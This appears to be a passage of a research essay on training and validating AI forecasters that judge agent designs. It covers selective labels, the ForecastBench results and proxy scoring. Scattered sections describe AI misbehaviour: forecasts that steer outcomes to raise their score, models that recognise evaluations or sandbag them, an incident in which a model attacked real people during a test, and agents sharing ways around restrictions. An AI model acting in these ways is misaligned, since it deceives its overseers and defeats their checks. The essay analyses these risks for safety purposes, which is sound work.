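Language models trained to forecast have mostly had no chance to influence outcomes, because their training questions were already resolved. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 100,000 historical questions, most of them synthetic. Its best system, an ensemble of seven training runs, had an average squared error of 0.190 on recent questions and did significantly better than much larger models. *AlphaBet* (2026) also trains on resolved questions, with a reward that adds up scores from several forecast dates. In live use, a model could increase this total by making an early forecast that made later ones easier, but it can't do so on questions that are already resolved.

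In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on another 965. The model had only information from before a cutoff date, and a separate system determined the outcome without access to the forecast, so the forecast could not influence the result.

The experiment compared five strictly proper scoring rules. An ideal score-seeking expert would report the same probabilities under all of them, but the trained models did not:

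| Training | Average squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Quadratic rule | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic rule | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| A rule that emphasizes forecasts near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

Turtel and colleagues ran training only once per rule for this comparison, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Even so, theorems about the best possible report, whether they concern honesty or manipulation, are an imperfect guide to what a model learns in 200 training steps.

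*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) singles out a different approach, *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains models on questions that are still open. Every day at 20:00, the system gives a model up to 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. The model searches the web and gives a probability, and the system stores its work. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, scores the forecasts and updates the model. Three small open models generally became more accurate over eight days of this training.

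In *FutureWorld*, the model answers before the outcomes are known, but this doesn't by itself let the model influence them. The system stores the forecasts until it can score them, and a forecast about the weather in Dallas doesn't change the weather there. If a company published such forecasts or acted on them while training continued, some would affect the outcomes they predict.

The details of the training method would then matter a great deal. Turtel and colleagues have the model write eight forecasts for each question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Hudson's zero-sum rule rewards each forecast by its score minus the average score of the others. Subtracting the average of all eight instead gives exactly seven-eighths of that reward. Because all eight forecasts are scored against the same outcome, if a company acted on one of them and the outcome became more predictable,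 their scores would tend to rise together, and the comparison would cancel that gain. Han and colleagues compare four forecasts per question in a similar way.

This common method may therefore give some accidental protection against steering. The protection would disappear if each forecast led to its own decision and outcome, as in a simulation that the developer reruns for every answer. This protection would not help if the developer then kept the version with the best live score. A self-fulfilling forecast could still gain by making the other forecasts in its group wrong.

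### Whether language models follow such incentives

No published study appears to have trained a language model on forecasts that determine which option someone takes, when only the forecast for that option is scored. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes fairly close. It studies language-model agents that report how relevant they are, with a limited number of places going to the highest reports. It uses payments and occasional audits to discourage false reports. But these agents lie to win a place, not to make an outcome easier to predict.

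Another experiment tested whether language models follow a scoring incentive. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gave models a menu of possible reports, some truthful and some not. Suppressing information had the highest expected payoff under one audit rule, and telling the truth had the highest under another. When the menu listed each report's expected payoff, the models overwhelmingly chose the report with the highest one. When they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rule, they chose the truth much less often.

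This suggests that the tested models would exploit a gap in scoring if someone pointed it out, but are much worse at finding one. That is only mildly reassuring, because a model that fails to find the highest-scoring report isn't necessarily honest, and stronger models will probably be better at finding it. The experiment also tested only single choices, not what models learn over many rounds of training.

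### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test could use simulated agent designs whose failure rates the researchers can measure. A language model would forecast how two designs might fail, a simulated developer would build the one that looked safer, and the researchers would train the model using only the score of the forecast for that design. They would also run the rejected design, keeping the result out of training, to check the forecast that a real developer could not.

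The safer design should be the more predictable one in half of the pairs and the less predictable one in the other half, as with designs C and D. A model that steers would understate the safer design's safety mainly when that design is the less predictable one, whereas ordinary errors should not follow that pattern. Many of the pairs should be close, so that a small distortion in the forecast can change the decision.

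The researchers would need to train at least three groups of models:

- In the first group, a random draw chooses the design, so forecasts have no influence in training or in the final test.
- In the second, forecasts guide the choice throughout training, and each forecast gets its own outcome.
- In the third, training is the same as in the first group, but in the final test the models learn that their forecasts will guide the choice.

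If steering appeared only in the second group, that would mean the danger comes from rewarding consequences, which consequence-invariant training forbids. Steering in the third group would be worse, because it would show that a model can learn to pursue its score from settled questions and then do the same in live decisions, so restricting rewards is not enough. A fourth group, in which researchers keep the versions with the best live scores, would test the effect of selection.

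Rising accuracy alone would not prove steering. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two while an AI predicted their choices. The AI's prediction method never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people adapted to its predictions. The test should therefore check for false forecasts that favor the more predictable design, and its simulated developer should follow a fixed rule.

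If no group steered, the researchers would still need to know whether the models were capable of it. They could show the same models the expected score of each possible report and see whether they then chose a false report that scored higher than the honest one. If the models did so, but had never learned to in training, that would be good evidence that this kind of training is safe at their level of ability. The researchers would need to run a new test for more capable models.

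## Whether accuracy on checkable questions carries over to designs never built

A predictor with no interest in steering anyone can still be wrong. Its record covers designs the developer built and ordinary events such as elections and interest rates. A developer that trusts its forecast about a rejected design is assuming that its accuracy carries over to designs that were never built.

### From 1% to 81%

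In the earlier example, a company considered 100 designs, built 20 and saw one of them cause serious harm. Building all 100 would have caused one serious harm if the 80 rejected designs were all safe, and 81 if they were all dangerous. The outcomes alone are therefore compatible with any overall harm rate from 1% to 81%.

A longer record under the same rule would not narrow this range, however precisely it measured the harm rate among built designs. To narrow it, the company has to assume something about the rejected designs or find evidence about them.

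| Assumption about the eighty rejected designs | Harm rate if the company had built all hundred |
|---|---|
| None | 1% to 81% |
| At least as dangerous as the built designs | 5% to 81% |
| At least as dangerous, and at most ten times as dangerous | 5% to 41% |
| Exactly as dangerous as the built designs | 5% |
| As dangerous as the predictor forecast, on average | 33% |

It is fairly safe to assume that the rejected designs were at least as dangerous as the built ones, because this only requires the company to have chosen no worse than chance. But it raises the bottom of the range by just four points. Lowering the top requires a limit on how bad the rejected designs could be, and outcomes from built designs don't provide one. The last row gives a single answer by assuming what the company wanted to check. (The middle three rows also take the 5% rate at face value, although one harm in twenty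 is compatible with a true rate as high as 25%.)

Statisticians usually get a single answer by making two other assumptions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states for decisions of this kind. The first is that cases with the same recorded features have the same risk whether or not the decision-maker approved them. This fails if the decision-maker relied on unrecorded information, such as a reviewer's bad feeling about a demonstration. The second, called overlap, is that every kind of case has some chance of approval. The company in the example never builds a design with a forecast of 10% or more, so overlap fails for all eighty rejected designs.

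### What courts and hospitals do about missing outcomes

Courts, banks and hospitals also see outcomes for only some of their cases, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of a judge deciding on bail, who knows every defendant's criminal history but can learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only by releasing them. An algorithm that looks accurate on released defendants may be badly wrong about those kept in jail.

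*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduced a method called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose two review boards each receive a hundred designs, drawn at random from the same pool. The strict board builds 30, and three cause harm. The lenient board builds 60, and nine cause harm. To test whether a predictor would have chosen better than the strict board, an analyst takes the lenient board's 60 designs and removes the 30 the predictor rated most likely to cause harm. If only one of the remaining 30 caused harm, the predictor chose better than the strict board while approving the same number.

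The comparison uses only real outcomes, so nobody has to guess what an unbuilt design would have done. The method works even if the boards relied on information that the predictor didn't have. The paper tested it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

Contraction requires similar cases that different people decided differently. Because the lenient board used a lower threshold for approval, it approved some designs of the kind that the strict board rejects, and their outcomes can be observed. The comparison also assumes that the predictor would have rejected the 40 designs that even the lenient board rejected. It provides no evidence about how dangerous those 40 were, so the harm rate among all hundred of the lenient board's designs could be anywhere from 9% to 49%.

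Few of these conditions hold for advanced AI agents. Companies differ in how much risk they accept, but nobody assigns designs to them at random, and each company uses its own safeguards with its models. Any responsible board would reject the most dangerous designs, so there is no lenient board whose approvals would let us test the forecasts that matter most.

Another approach is to extrapolate. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that a model's average error across all cases can't be determined without further assumptions, then estimates risk from the cases with known outcomes and uses those estimates in place of the missing outcomes. For example, if 2% of built agents with 10 software tools caused harm and 6% of those with 30 tools did, extending the trend in a straight line would give 18% for a rejected agent with 90 tools. That estimate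 would be reasonable if each tool adds about the same risk, but poor if agents with more than 50 tools can do something new.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail even if the data include everything the experts knew, because past decisions can leave some kinds of case with no outcomes at all. They propose using cases on which experts consistently agree. In a design review, this could mean treating a design that every reviewer would reject as if it had caused harm. A predictor trained on such data learns the reviewers' opinion of the rejected designs. If the reviewers all share an unfounded fear of some feature, the training data will include their false alarms.

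Medicine has a close parallel to the rejected design, because a treatment decision can mean that nobody ever finds out whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses this problem in forecasts of neurological recovery. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients with a known outcome. For the others, it compares the models with experts' guesses about what would have happened, which it describes as imperfect but clinically meaningful. A developer could likewise report a predictor's results on rejected designs separately, as agreement with experts rather than accuracy.

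Ignoring missing outcomes can make a predictor steadily worse. In a small example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, a model accepts only one of two groups, and everyone it accepts turns out well. Each retraining on the accepted cases makes the model more confident, until it reaches the most extreme setting available. The rejected group has no outcomes that could correct the model.

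### How good AI forecasters are at ordinary questions

AI systems now forecast ordinary questions very well. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people selected for their exceptional accuracy. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and half from databases of figures such as share prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

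The superforecasters in that comparison had made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute adjusted statistically for the different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but people also came out slightly ahead in a more recent contest. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

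A more relevant doubt for a developer is how much of the accuracy comes from other forecasters. On market questions, ForecastBench shows each system the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reanalyzed more than 420,000 market forecasts and found that 442 of 527 entrants did significantly worse than the price they had seen. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

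Dominus also compared ForecastBench's own baseline models with and without the price. These models lack the tools that the leading systems use. On ForecastBench's index, perfect forecasts score 100% and uninformed guesses score 50%, according to Epoch AI.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who simply repeats the price | 70.9 |

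Without the price, these models did barely better than guessing. The leading systems are much stronger and can search for information themselves, so the table probably understates how well they could do without the price. But a developer with a new and confidential design has no market price to give the predictor, and there may be nothing on the internet about how such an agent behaves. A high score on public questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a predictor would do without market prices or relevant online information.

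Accuracy on other questions may also fail to carry over because these forecasts are about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, accepts that AI forecasters match or beat the best people on traditional questions, but describes AI as an anomaly because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI went on to solve one. The usual method of starting from historical rates and adjusting slightly may do badly in a field that changes so fast. A forecaster that underestimates what agents can do would also tend to underestimate the harm they can cause. Some experts think the underestimates may come from a single mistake that affects many related questions, in which case they could disappear as forecasters catch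 up.

Specialist knowledge does not clearly solve this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats to humanity, including AI. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Their records therefore give a developer no reason to prefer either group's view of the long-term dangers.

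### Worlds that can run twice

To test directly whether accuracy carries over, researchers need questions with known answers about options that were not taken. They can get these from a simulation by saving it at some point, changing one thing and letting it run on. The result shows what would have happened with that change.

IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services, took this approach in a program on counterfactual forecasts, which IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* defines as statements about what would have happened in different circumstances. The program started from a problem much like a developer's. After an intelligence failure, analysts conclude that another method would have avoided it, but nobody can rerun history to check. IARPA therefore had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations and compared methods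 by their accuracy there.

Researchers who analyzed simulated games in a counterfactual forecasting competition found that teams did best when they combined several judgments from each member instead of one. This is useful for anyone assembling a panel to review a rejected design, but it doesn't show whether the best ordinary forecasters are also the best counterfactual forecasters.

An AI model that forecasts events well may not forecast as well once someone specifies a condition or intervention. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. They are preparing a benchmark to measure the difference.

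*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) scores forecasts, including causal ones, about Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight. A forecaster reads a report of about 300 lines on the state of a game at turn 60, then answers questions about what will happen over the next 210 turns. For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, make a change and continue playing. In pilot tests, they either changed one civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold.

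Models that predict well in Freeciv also tend to predict real events well, but only moderately so. Across 30 models, the correlation between their rankings in the game and on ForecastBench was 0.43, so a developer could easily be wrong to assume that the best predictor in one setting is also the best in the other.

The results for interventions are harder to interpret. All nine models in the pilots gained on average from learning about the intervention. As a control, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 questions with conditional wording but no real change, and its average squared error stayed about the same, at 0.165 compared with 0.169. With the change to a republic, the error rose to 0.360. Lee and colleagues infer that the model was responding to the intervention and not just to the wording. But always answering 50% would give an error of 0.25, so 0.360 is no evidence that the model could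 predict the altered world well.

The models forecast extreme outcomes poorly. In a related analysis, they estimated a level that each civilization's treasury had a 10% chance of falling below. On questions 180 to 210 turns ahead, about half of the treasuries fell below that level. If a predictor made the same error about agents, a harm it called a 10% risk would happen about half the time.

Lee and colleagues present the interventions as demonstrations, and the game's computer players follow fixed rules. An AI agent might adapt to the people overseeing it, which makes it harder to forecast than a Freeciv opponent. A developer would get the most from this method by building the simulation around AI agents. Researchers could also run each altered game many times with different random events and compare forecasts with how often the outcome occurs, rather than with a single result.

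### Substitutes for the missing outcome

If no simulation is good enough, a developer can use reciprocal scoring, a method developed by Ezra Karger and colleagues that doesn't require an outcome. Forecasters in two skilled groups predict the other group's median forecast and are scored on how close they come. Neither group knows what the other will report, so a forecaster's best estimate of the truth is a natural guess. The method works equally well for rejected designs, because the other group's median exists whether or not anyone builds them.

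Self-resolving markets apply a similar idea to a sequence of traders. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, score each trader against someone with more information. The market may end after any report, and the final forecast determines what all but a few of the traders get. If a trader reports *p* and the better-informed forecast is *r*, the trader's score is

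*r* × ln *p* + (1 − *r*) × ln(1 − *p*).

This is the logarithmic rule with *r* in place of the outcome. In the earlier example of a hundred designs with hidden flaws, an outsider gives a design a 21% chance of causing harm. An insider who has seen the test results will say 5.8% if the design passed and 36.2% if it failed, and the outsider considers the two results equally likely. The insider's two possible forecasts average 21%, so the outsider's expected score is highest for a report of 21%. In general, people should expect a better-informed forecast to equal their own on average, so they get the highest expected score by reporting their own forecast honestly.

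The method fails if the better-informed traders share the outsider's mistake. Suppose a design's true risk is 40%, but everyone has read the same reassuring document and reports 5%. Each trader scores about −0.20. Someone who notices the flaw and reports 40% would score worse, about −0.53, if the final forecast stayed at 5%. In theory, later traders would see the unusual report and learn from it, but they might not if they were copies of one AI model that had all missed the same flaw.

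*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) considers this design closer to peer prediction than to a real market. It questions settling an ordinary prediction market at the final price, since traders would have no reason to consider anything except what other traders will pay. A market on whether scientific findings would replicate doesn't resolve this doubt, even though it got 75% of them right and its organizers paid out on final prices because the replications were taking too long. The traders had expected to be paid on real outcomes when they made their forecasts, so they had the usual reason to be accurate.

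Consistency checks need neither outcomes nor other forecasters. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists logical rules that a set of probabilities should satisfy. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, two wordings of the same question should get the same answer, and an event can't be more likely than another event it implies.

Suppose a predictor gives a 30% chance that design 57 will cause serious harm if built, and an 85% chance that it won't. These add up to 115%, so at least one must be wrong by 7.5 points or more. Unlike agreement between forecasters, this inconsistency is conclusive evidence, and the developer can find it without building anything.

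But passing the checks is very weak evidence of accuracy. In the earlier example of an agent with shared memory, three possible priors implied risks of 3.9%, 9.6% and 21%. A predictor with any of these priors could pass every check, yet at most one of the three estimates can be right. Passing is even weaker evidence of accuracy for a predictor like Scientist AI, because its training would penalize inconsistency and so teach it to be consistent whether or not it was accurate.

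All three substitutes are therefore better at exposing carelessness than at exposing shared misconceptions. A developer can reduce this weakness by using forecasters with different training and information, or by giving one group test results that the others lack. For a new kind of agent, though, the most serious danger may be one that none of the forecasters has thought of.

### Testing the design itself

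A developer can also build a small version of a rejected design and run it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do little damage. If the developer tests all eighty rejected designs this way, 24 behave dangerously, and those 24 would have caused harm after release, then at least 25 of the original hundred were dangerous, counting the released design that caused harm. If at most a tenth of the other 56 were also dangerous, the overall rate lies between 25% and 31%, a much narrower range than 1% to 81%.

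The top of the new range depends on how reliably a pass shows that a design is safe. If up to half of the designs that passed could still be dangerous, the top rises from 31% to 53%. The scheme that pays predictors to forecast test results also depends on how reliable a pass is.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in use if the agent can recognize the test and behave well until it ends. The developer then has to rely more on monitoring the agent in use, which is also becoming harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers can't yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, which makes it more important to track what they do. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make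 it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

The institute has also studied directly whether models recognize its tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It also measured how well the models could distinguish the simulation from real use. Both measurements are necessary because the absence of sabotage is reassuring only if the model can't detect the simulation or would behave the same way in real use.

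A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily act differently. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity for a connection between the two. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made behavior better or worse, or by how much. Correcting the test results for awareness would require knowing both.

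Anthropic has acknowledged the problem in general terms. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company found models changed their behavior in some scenarios after recognizing an evaluation. In its risk report, Anthropic also warns that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, for instance to improve its chances of being deployed.

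The effect on a forecast can be large. Suppose a design has a 30% chance of being harmful, and safe designs fail a test 10% of the time:

| Share of harmful designs that fail the test | Chance of harm after a pass | Chance of harm after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9% | 77% |
| 20%, because most recognize the test | 28% | 46% |

If most harmful designs recognize the test, passing it lowers the estimated risk only from 30% to 28%, while failing it still raises the estimate considerably. Bad behavior in a test is therefore more informative than good behavior, although a developer might be tempted to dismiss it by arguing that the agent knew nothing was real.

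An incident at AISI shows why that would be a mistake. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says it believes it is in a simulation.

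Staged release avoids some of these problems by starting with a few real customers. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic initially gave that model only to cybersecurity firms, which could use it to repair important software, and wider access would depend on how that went. The first stage produces real outcomes for a model that the company was not willing to release to everyone, so it can test a forecast that would have gone untested if the company had rejected the model outright.

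Its evidence is weakest for rare harms. If an agent completes 3,000 tasks without causing harm, the developer can be 95% confident that it causes harm in fewer than one task in a thousand. A full release that handled a million tasks a day could stay within that limit and still cause almost a thousand harms a day. The calculation also holds only if later users and tasks resemble the early ones, and security firms are not typical customers. Some dangers appear only at scale. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and a trial with ten might have shown nothing unusual.

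For a design that could cause a catastrophe, even a small first stage of deployment may be too dangerous. The developer then has only sandbox tests and what it can learn from the design's code, its training and similar agents.

### Checking the reasons

A forecast of 36% is hard to check without an outcome, but the reasons for it are often easier to test. Suppose a predictor warns that an agent with shared memory is dangerous because its copies will use the memory to tell each other how to get around their restrictions. The developer can put a few copies in a sandbox, block something they need, and read what they write to the memory. If they share a way around the block, the developer has confirmed the main reason for the warning without releasing the agent.

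If the copies never do this, even under varied and realistic conditions, the developer has grounds to ask for a new forecast and perhaps to reconsider the design. Examining the reasons behind a forecast can therefore expose some false alarms that would never show up in a track record.

A reassuring forecast is harder to check than a warning, because one demonstration can confirm that copies are able to get around a restriction, but no number of failed attempts can prove that they aren't. A developer should therefore demand more evidence for a forecast of 2% than for one of 36%, especially if the agent might recognize when it is being tested.

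AI companies already publish reasons of this kind. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, presents evidence from earlier models, from the monitoring of training, and about the model's ability to keep secrets. Anthropic concluded that overall risk was very low but higher than for previous models. An outside expert who disagrees can say which piece of evidence seems weak, and Anthropic can run another test. However, Anthropic removed some text from the public version because it judged that the text would help people misuse the model or reveal sensitive commercial information. It gave the full text to an internal review team, so outsiders have to rely partly on that team.

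Even sound reasons don't determine a probability. Two reviewers could agree that copies of an agent share ways around restrictions in a sandbox, yet one could put the chance of serious harm at 10% and the other at 40% because they expect the real safeguards to work differently. A predictor's general record matters most in this last step from evidence to number, since the step can't be tested separately for a design that nobody releases. The reasons can also all be true and leave out the one that matters. A developer can ask the predictor what else could go wrong and have other people look for omissions, but they may all miss a danger that none of them has encountered.
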